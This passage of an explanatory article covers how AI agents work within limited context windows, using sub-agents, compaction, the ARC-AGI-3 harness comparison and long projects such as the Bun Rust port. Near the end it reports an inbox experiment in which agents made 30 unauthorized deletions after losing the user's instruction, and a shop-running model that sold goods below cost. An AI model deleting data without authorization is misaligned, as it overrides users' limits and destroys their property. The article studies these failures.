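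The method also depends on how well the model can program. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, a weaker model, the Oolong score fell from 48 with one level of recursion to 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to syntax errors, which can multiply with extra levels of calls. Dividing the task badly can also lower scores. In a test of long reasoning problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32%.

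### Sub-agents with separate windows

A sub-agent is another call or series of calls to a model, with its own window and part of the job. The main agent writes a task description, the sub-agent does the work, and only the sub-agent's final report enters the main agent's window. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stack of texts, with only the top one given to the model.

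If the main agent has 500,000 tokens free, it can take in 500 sub-agent reports of 1,000 tokens each. If each sub-agent has read nearly a million tokens, together they have covered almost 500 million, more than the Linux kernel's source code contains.

A report of 1,000 tokens on a million tokens of text leaves out nearly everything, but a sub-agent, unlike a model writing an ordinary compaction, knows the question before it writes. A sub-agent asked whether a contract allows early termination can leave out the payment terms without harm. But if the contract also forbids naming the customer in public, the sub-agent may not mention it because nobody asked about it. And if two suspicious invoices go to different sub-agents, neither can notice that they are duplicates.

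*Beyond Compaction* describes one such system, Context-Folding, by Sun and colleagues. The agent opens a branch for a demanding subtask, and when the branch ends, only a message from it remains in the main thread. This kept the main thread at around 8,000 tokens while the agent processed over 100,000 in total. The researchers had to train the model to work this way, penalizing it for letting the main thread get too full and for straying from the subtask inside a branch. Like any summary, the message can also introduce mistakes.

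Zhang and colleagues object that a main agent can delegate only a limited number of tasks if it has to write out every task description, whereas a program can start thousands of calls in a loop. A harness can combine the two methods by letting code create the sub-agents.

### Letting the model decide what to remove

In most products, the harness decides when to compact. A model might do better, since it is doing the work and could wait until it finishes a subtask. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA with four recent models.

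In the ordinary setup, the harness summarized the history at 80% of a token budget and kept the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the alternative setup, the model could replace any range of events with its own summary and later fetch the originals by number. It also saw how full the window was and received a warning near the limit. The researchers varied the budget from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and used OfficeQA Pro v2, a set of 90 questions about American government finances that require reading long documents.

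At 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 21% to 56% (about 19 questions to 50). The difference is far too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to better timing alone, because the model could also fetch original text and check how much room it had. The ordinary harness may also have been a weak baseline at this budget, since ten recent events that include long documents can fill much of a 32,000-token prompt.

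The gains shrank as the budget grew, and on a set of machine learning competitions they were small and appeared only at the tightest budgets. Devoto and colleagues use small budgets to imitate much longer tasks, but they acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce every aspect of them.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted their history in 42% to 53% of tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. When Opus received the warning, it usually gave an answer and stopped, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish too early near the end of its window. At small budgets, Opus did worse with control over its context than without it.

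Results also depend on instructions about when to compact. The researchers had told the models to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget. Without that instruction, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and at budgets of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points below the ordinary harness. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* similarly reports that models used a compaction tool unevenly until they also received a short checklist, which told them to compact after settling a subtask and not in the middle of a derivation. With the checklist, three search agents scored 5 to 9 points higher than without compaction, at 30% to 70% lower cost.

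Newer models don't manage this reliably either. *CTXAgent* (2026) gave seven models the same instruction to manage their own context. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never called the compaction tool in six sessions, and the flagship models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results.

Changing an old part of the history also takes computation, because the provider normally has to reprocess everything after the change. Devoto and colleagues tested software that keeps the cached computation for the unchanged text, which gives only an approximate result. With one open model, it reduced the computation for reading prompts by 4% to 15% per request, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

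### Knowing what to look for

All of these designs can fail when nothing in the prompt suggests that the missing information exists. Suppose a customer said in March that her data must stay on servers in Germany. In October, an agent moves the company's backups to a cheaper data centre in Ireland. The March conversation may be in a searchable log, and a search for "Germany" would find it, but neither the agent nor a sub-agent it asks to compare prices has a reason to run that search.

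The benchmarks mostly don't test for this problem. Each question in BrowseComp-Plus makes clear what kind of information is missing, and the documents with the answer are always in the collection. High scores there are good evidence that models can find text when they know they need it, but they provide little evidence about the backup case.

In Devoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived text after at least 19% of its compactions, Kimi after at least 7% and DeepSeek after at least 3%. A low rate could mean that the summaries were good enough or that the models didn't notice what was missing. Salle and colleagues' finding that a saved transcript brought no clear improvement is ambiguous in the same way.

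One partial remedy is to include in every prompt a short list of what the memory contains. The entry "customer restrictions on data storage" takes a few tokens and might be enough to make the agent check the memory. But someone has to choose the entries, and an entry like "March conversations" would not help.

The harness can also supply information that the model hasn't requested. In the bug-fix session, it added a project rule when the model opened the code the rule covered. A company could have its harness load every rule about customer data before any command that moves files. This works well for dangers someone has anticipated.

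A program could check the entire memory before an important action by asking a model whether each piece is relevant. Checking a year of speech at work, about 22 million tokens, would cost around $22 at Claude Haiku 4.5's input price. That is worth paying before deleting a database, but far too expensive before each of the hundreds of small steps in a day's work. The check could still miss the customer's request, because the model might not recognize that a remark about Germany matters to a decision about backups in Ireland.

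## Whether the limits bind on long projects

Researchers can test whether lost context holds a model back by keeping the model and task the same and changing only what text carries over from one call to the next. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, came close to doing this with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

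### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve all the games, most of them within a few minutes. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so general knowledge helps very little and a model has to learn each game by playing it.

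The 62.7% score compares the number of actions the model took on each level with the number people needed. A model loses credit for levels it solves inefficiently as well as for levels it fails, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It provides everything needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning (the text it writes for itself before acting) between requests and to compact long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

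| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

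The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 when both use low effort. Effort hardly affected scores with the adapter, and ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be chance. With the standard harness, more effort usually helped, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work the game out again before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

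With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

### What the gap isolates

The weights and the games were the same in both conditions, but the harnesses differed in at least two ways: retained reasoning and compaction. An earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol from July, reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), helps narrow down the cause. At that time the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but not the thinking behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many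 output tokens.

Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. After a hundred moves, the start of the game was no longer in the model's context. OpenAI's own harness had a limit of 175,000 tokens, which is nearly the same size because almost every character in these grids is a separate token. The extra 25 points therefore came from better use of about the same amount of context. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts prompts several times as long, but neither harness used the extra length.

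OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting. But the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even when reasoning effort was set to none. Unless Astra reasons privately at that effort level, it had no private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference in handling the history must explain the gain. Astra also did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into notes that survived. Neither inference is strong evidence about the higher effort levels, where the discarded reasoning was probably a serious loss.

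Part of the gap may come from training. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from compacted histories, so a harness that does neither runs them under unfamiliar conditions. A model trained to rely on its visible notes might lose much less. If so, the gap reflects Astra's dependence on the setup it was trained with, and overstates how much prompt-fed models in general would lose.

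François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such settings. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that comparisons between developers could become uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Some comparisons have been misleading because they mix scores from different harnesses or different sets of games. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score is for the public games and the Opus score is for a set that ARC Prize keeps off the web. By November 22, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and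 Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without naming the harness. The same column lists GPT-6's adapter score and GPT-5.6's standard score, which exaggerates the progress between the two models.

Despite these problems, a gap of at least 36 points at every effort level is strong evidence that lost context limited Astra's scores on the standard harness. It is weak evidence that models relying on the prompt for memory must fail at long work, because the weights stayed fixed in both conditions and the harness that compacted its history produced nearly perfect scores. By ARC Prize's count, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The games are also short, and their rules and goals never change, which makes it much easier to tell what a summary should keep.

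### Telling bad memory from bad judgment

When a model forgets something, the result can look like bad reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games by two older models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 steps but inferred that a click teleports the character, which ruined its second level. In another game it correctly worked out that objects moved as mirror images, then invented a rule about drilling. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble acting on them decisively.

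These seem to be errors of judgment, but the harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's trouble. OpenAI's researchers had a similar first impression of GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each move and made little progress, before they found that the harness was causing much of the confusion. A player who can't remember why she rejected an idea will keep coming back to it and look indecisive.

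Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the teleporting error. A perfect record of the game would have preserved the wrong theory along with the moves, and would have helped only if the model checked the theory against the moves. An agent called Retrodict does this by logging every frame and requiring each proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes another action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a developer-reported score of 99.9% for Retrodict on the public games.

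Other agents with some form of memory did far worse. One that collected confirmed knowledge in a single notes file scored 43.9%. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with both memory and code tools, scored only 5.2% when ARC Prize tested it. These differences may be due to the models as much as to the harnesses, because most entries don't name the model and the tests took place months apart. The developers also reported nearly all the scores themselves.

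Another comparison names its model but doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a searchable log and command-line tools, against an official score of 30.16%. The tools let the model test its theories as well as look up its past moves.

Giving the model the missing information and seeing whether it succeeds separates the two causes more cleanly. Agno, another maker of agent software, gave notes written by GPT-5.6 to a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The small model's score rose from 37.3 to 96.4, while its output fell from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. If the notes covered the same games, they may have contained the solutions. That would make the result less impressive, but it would still show that the small model could apply the rules once it had them. In that case, it had struggled to discover the rules,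 and more room for its own history might not have helped.

In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the user's instruction after compaction prevented 17 of the 30 unauthorized deletions, so losing that instruction explains somewhat more than half of them. The other 13 could reflect poor judgment or the loss of something else from the history.

### A port of half a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. At ten tokens per line, the Zig code alone comes to about 5.4 million tokens, more than five times the largest context window that Anthropic sells.

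In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He organized the work into about 50 workflows, each coordinating many agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages.

1. Sumner divided the translation into four parts. Each part had its own working copy of the code and 16 Claude agents, for a total of 64.
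2. The agents translated the code in about two days. Sumner had told them not to run Rust's build tool or any other slow command, so they couldn't check whether their code compiled.
3. Each commit went through two adversarial reviews, in which a reviewer looks for reasons to reject the work.
4. None of the finished code compiled at first. Claude went through it one unit at a time and fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

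If the translation were divided evenly, each agent would have about 8,400 lines of Zig, or 84,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context window. Agents also had little need to remember what earlier agents had done, because the Zig code specified what the program should do, the saved commits showed which parts were finished, and the compiler's errors listed what was still wrong. Bun's tests are JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can check a version of Bun written in any language.

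Sumner supplied most of the judgment about the project as a whole. He decided on the port because he was tired of worrying about crashes, as he says in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He chose the language, banned the slow commands, and changed an early arrangement of the agents when he noticed it was too slow. Willison calls the result an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents, and singles out the trial runs and adversarial reviews. A less experienced supervisor might well have got much less from the same model.

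Some independent evidence suggests that the port works. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and that it starts 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a Bun version number higher than any the project had publicly released. That supports the claim that Anthropic ships the Rust version, although widely used software can still contain rare faults.

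The port shows that a project can succeed when its text is several times larger than the window, although it wasn't a controlled test, because nobody repeated it with a larger or smaller window. The limit added the work of dividing the job, reviewing the parts and making them fit together. Translation is especially well suited to this approach, because the original defines the right behaviour and agents can translate many files separately.

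### A compiler without an original to copy

Anthropic's C compiler is a harder case because the agents had no existing version to translate. A C compiler turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described the project in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The finished compiler could compile the Linux kernel.

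Each session started with no memory of the previous ones. The agents kept notes on their progress in the project's files and claimed tasks by creating small text files that the others could see. Carlini didn't direct their daily work, but he put a lot of effort into the tests they used to check their progress. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel so that different agents could find faults in different parts of it.

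Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke working code, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. Lost context may have contributed, because an agent that doesn't know why a piece of code exists is more likely to damage it. But the agents couldn't repair all of the damage, even though the tests could detect it. A larger context window might have helped, but it probably wouldn't have been enough.

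### Running a shop

Running a business has no equivalent of a test suite. A bad price or a late order produces no error message, and its effect on profit may take weeks to appear. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the startup Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. A full run can exceed 20 million tokens. In the original setup, the model had only the latest 30,000 in context but could save notes and search them.

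Every model Backlund and Petersson tested had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. In one run, an agent treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived, failed to fill its vending machine and eventually declared the business closed. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when runs collapsed and when the context window filled up, and they concluded that memory limits were not the cause.

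This reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a 30,000-token window fills up in the first 0.2% of a 20-million-token run. Older text keeps dropping out after that, so a harmful loss could occur at almost any time, and forgetting an order is a memory failure whenever it happens. The agent that closed its business, however, seems to have misjudged its situation first, and a complete history might not have corrected the mistake. Running the same models with several window sizes would be a better test. The models in the original study date from early 2025, so its results don't show how often current models collapse in this way.

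Anthropic had a similar experience with a real shop in its San Francisco office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than they had cost. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the model announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Agreeing to the original discounts was poor judgment. The model may have resumed them because it forgot its plan, or it may have remembered the plan and given in again. Checking whether the plan was still in the prompt when the model next gave a discount would help distinguish these explanations.

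In office work, too, models often fail at something other than memory first. In the document-editing test by Laban and colleagues, removing unnecessary files from the prompt recovered only about a fifth of what GPT-5.4 had lost after 20 edits. Most of the remaining damage came from editing mistakes.

### The limit by type of work

The table applies the test for a binding limit to the experiments that changed the prompt text but not the model.

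| Work | Effect of changing the context | What held the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort) | Score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with the adapter | Lost context |
| Games that Astra solved with both harnesses | 49% fewer tokens with the adapter | Nothing, but lost context raised the cost |
| Following an instruction after compaction (gpt-oss-120b) | Repeating the instruction prevented more than half of the unauthorized deletions | The lost instruction, in about half the cases |
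| Software repairs (Claude Opus 4.5) | Almost no change when the harness discarded the history | Something other than context |
| Twenty edits to a document (GPT-5.4) | Score rose by 6 points without the unnecessary files | Mostly editing mistakes |

The limits bind most clearly when the model learns something during the work that isn't recorded anywhere else, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game, the findings of a long web search or a user's restrictions. The size of the window is rarely the immediate problem in these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score with almost the same amount of context, and restating an instruction takes only one sentence.

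For code with good tests, the limits mostly add work. Agents have to reread files, and someone has to divide up the project and write the tests. Salle and colleagues found that two of their models scored about the same across compaction thresholds, which fits this pattern, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex declined on one benchmark, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The extra work can also fall on people. Sumner and Carlini both spent effort on coordination that a single agent with room for the whole project might not have needed.

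In the models researchers have tested, mistakes in the work itself seem to cause failures in delicate edits and business decisions before memory limits do. That could change. If a better model stops misreading delivery schedules, forgetting an order may become the main reason its business fails. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with such a shift. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and at least 36 to that of Astra, a stronger model. However, the two tests used different games, and other weaknesses may have limited Sol's gain.

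A year-long job includes all of these kinds of work, and none of the experiments lasted nearly that long. An agent that maintains a company's software for a year can rely on the code and the tests for most repairs. It also has to remember why the company rejected a supplier in the spring and recognize in the autumn that the reason still applies. The Bun port gives little indication of how well an agent would do this, because Sumner was there for all 11 days and could remember such things himself.
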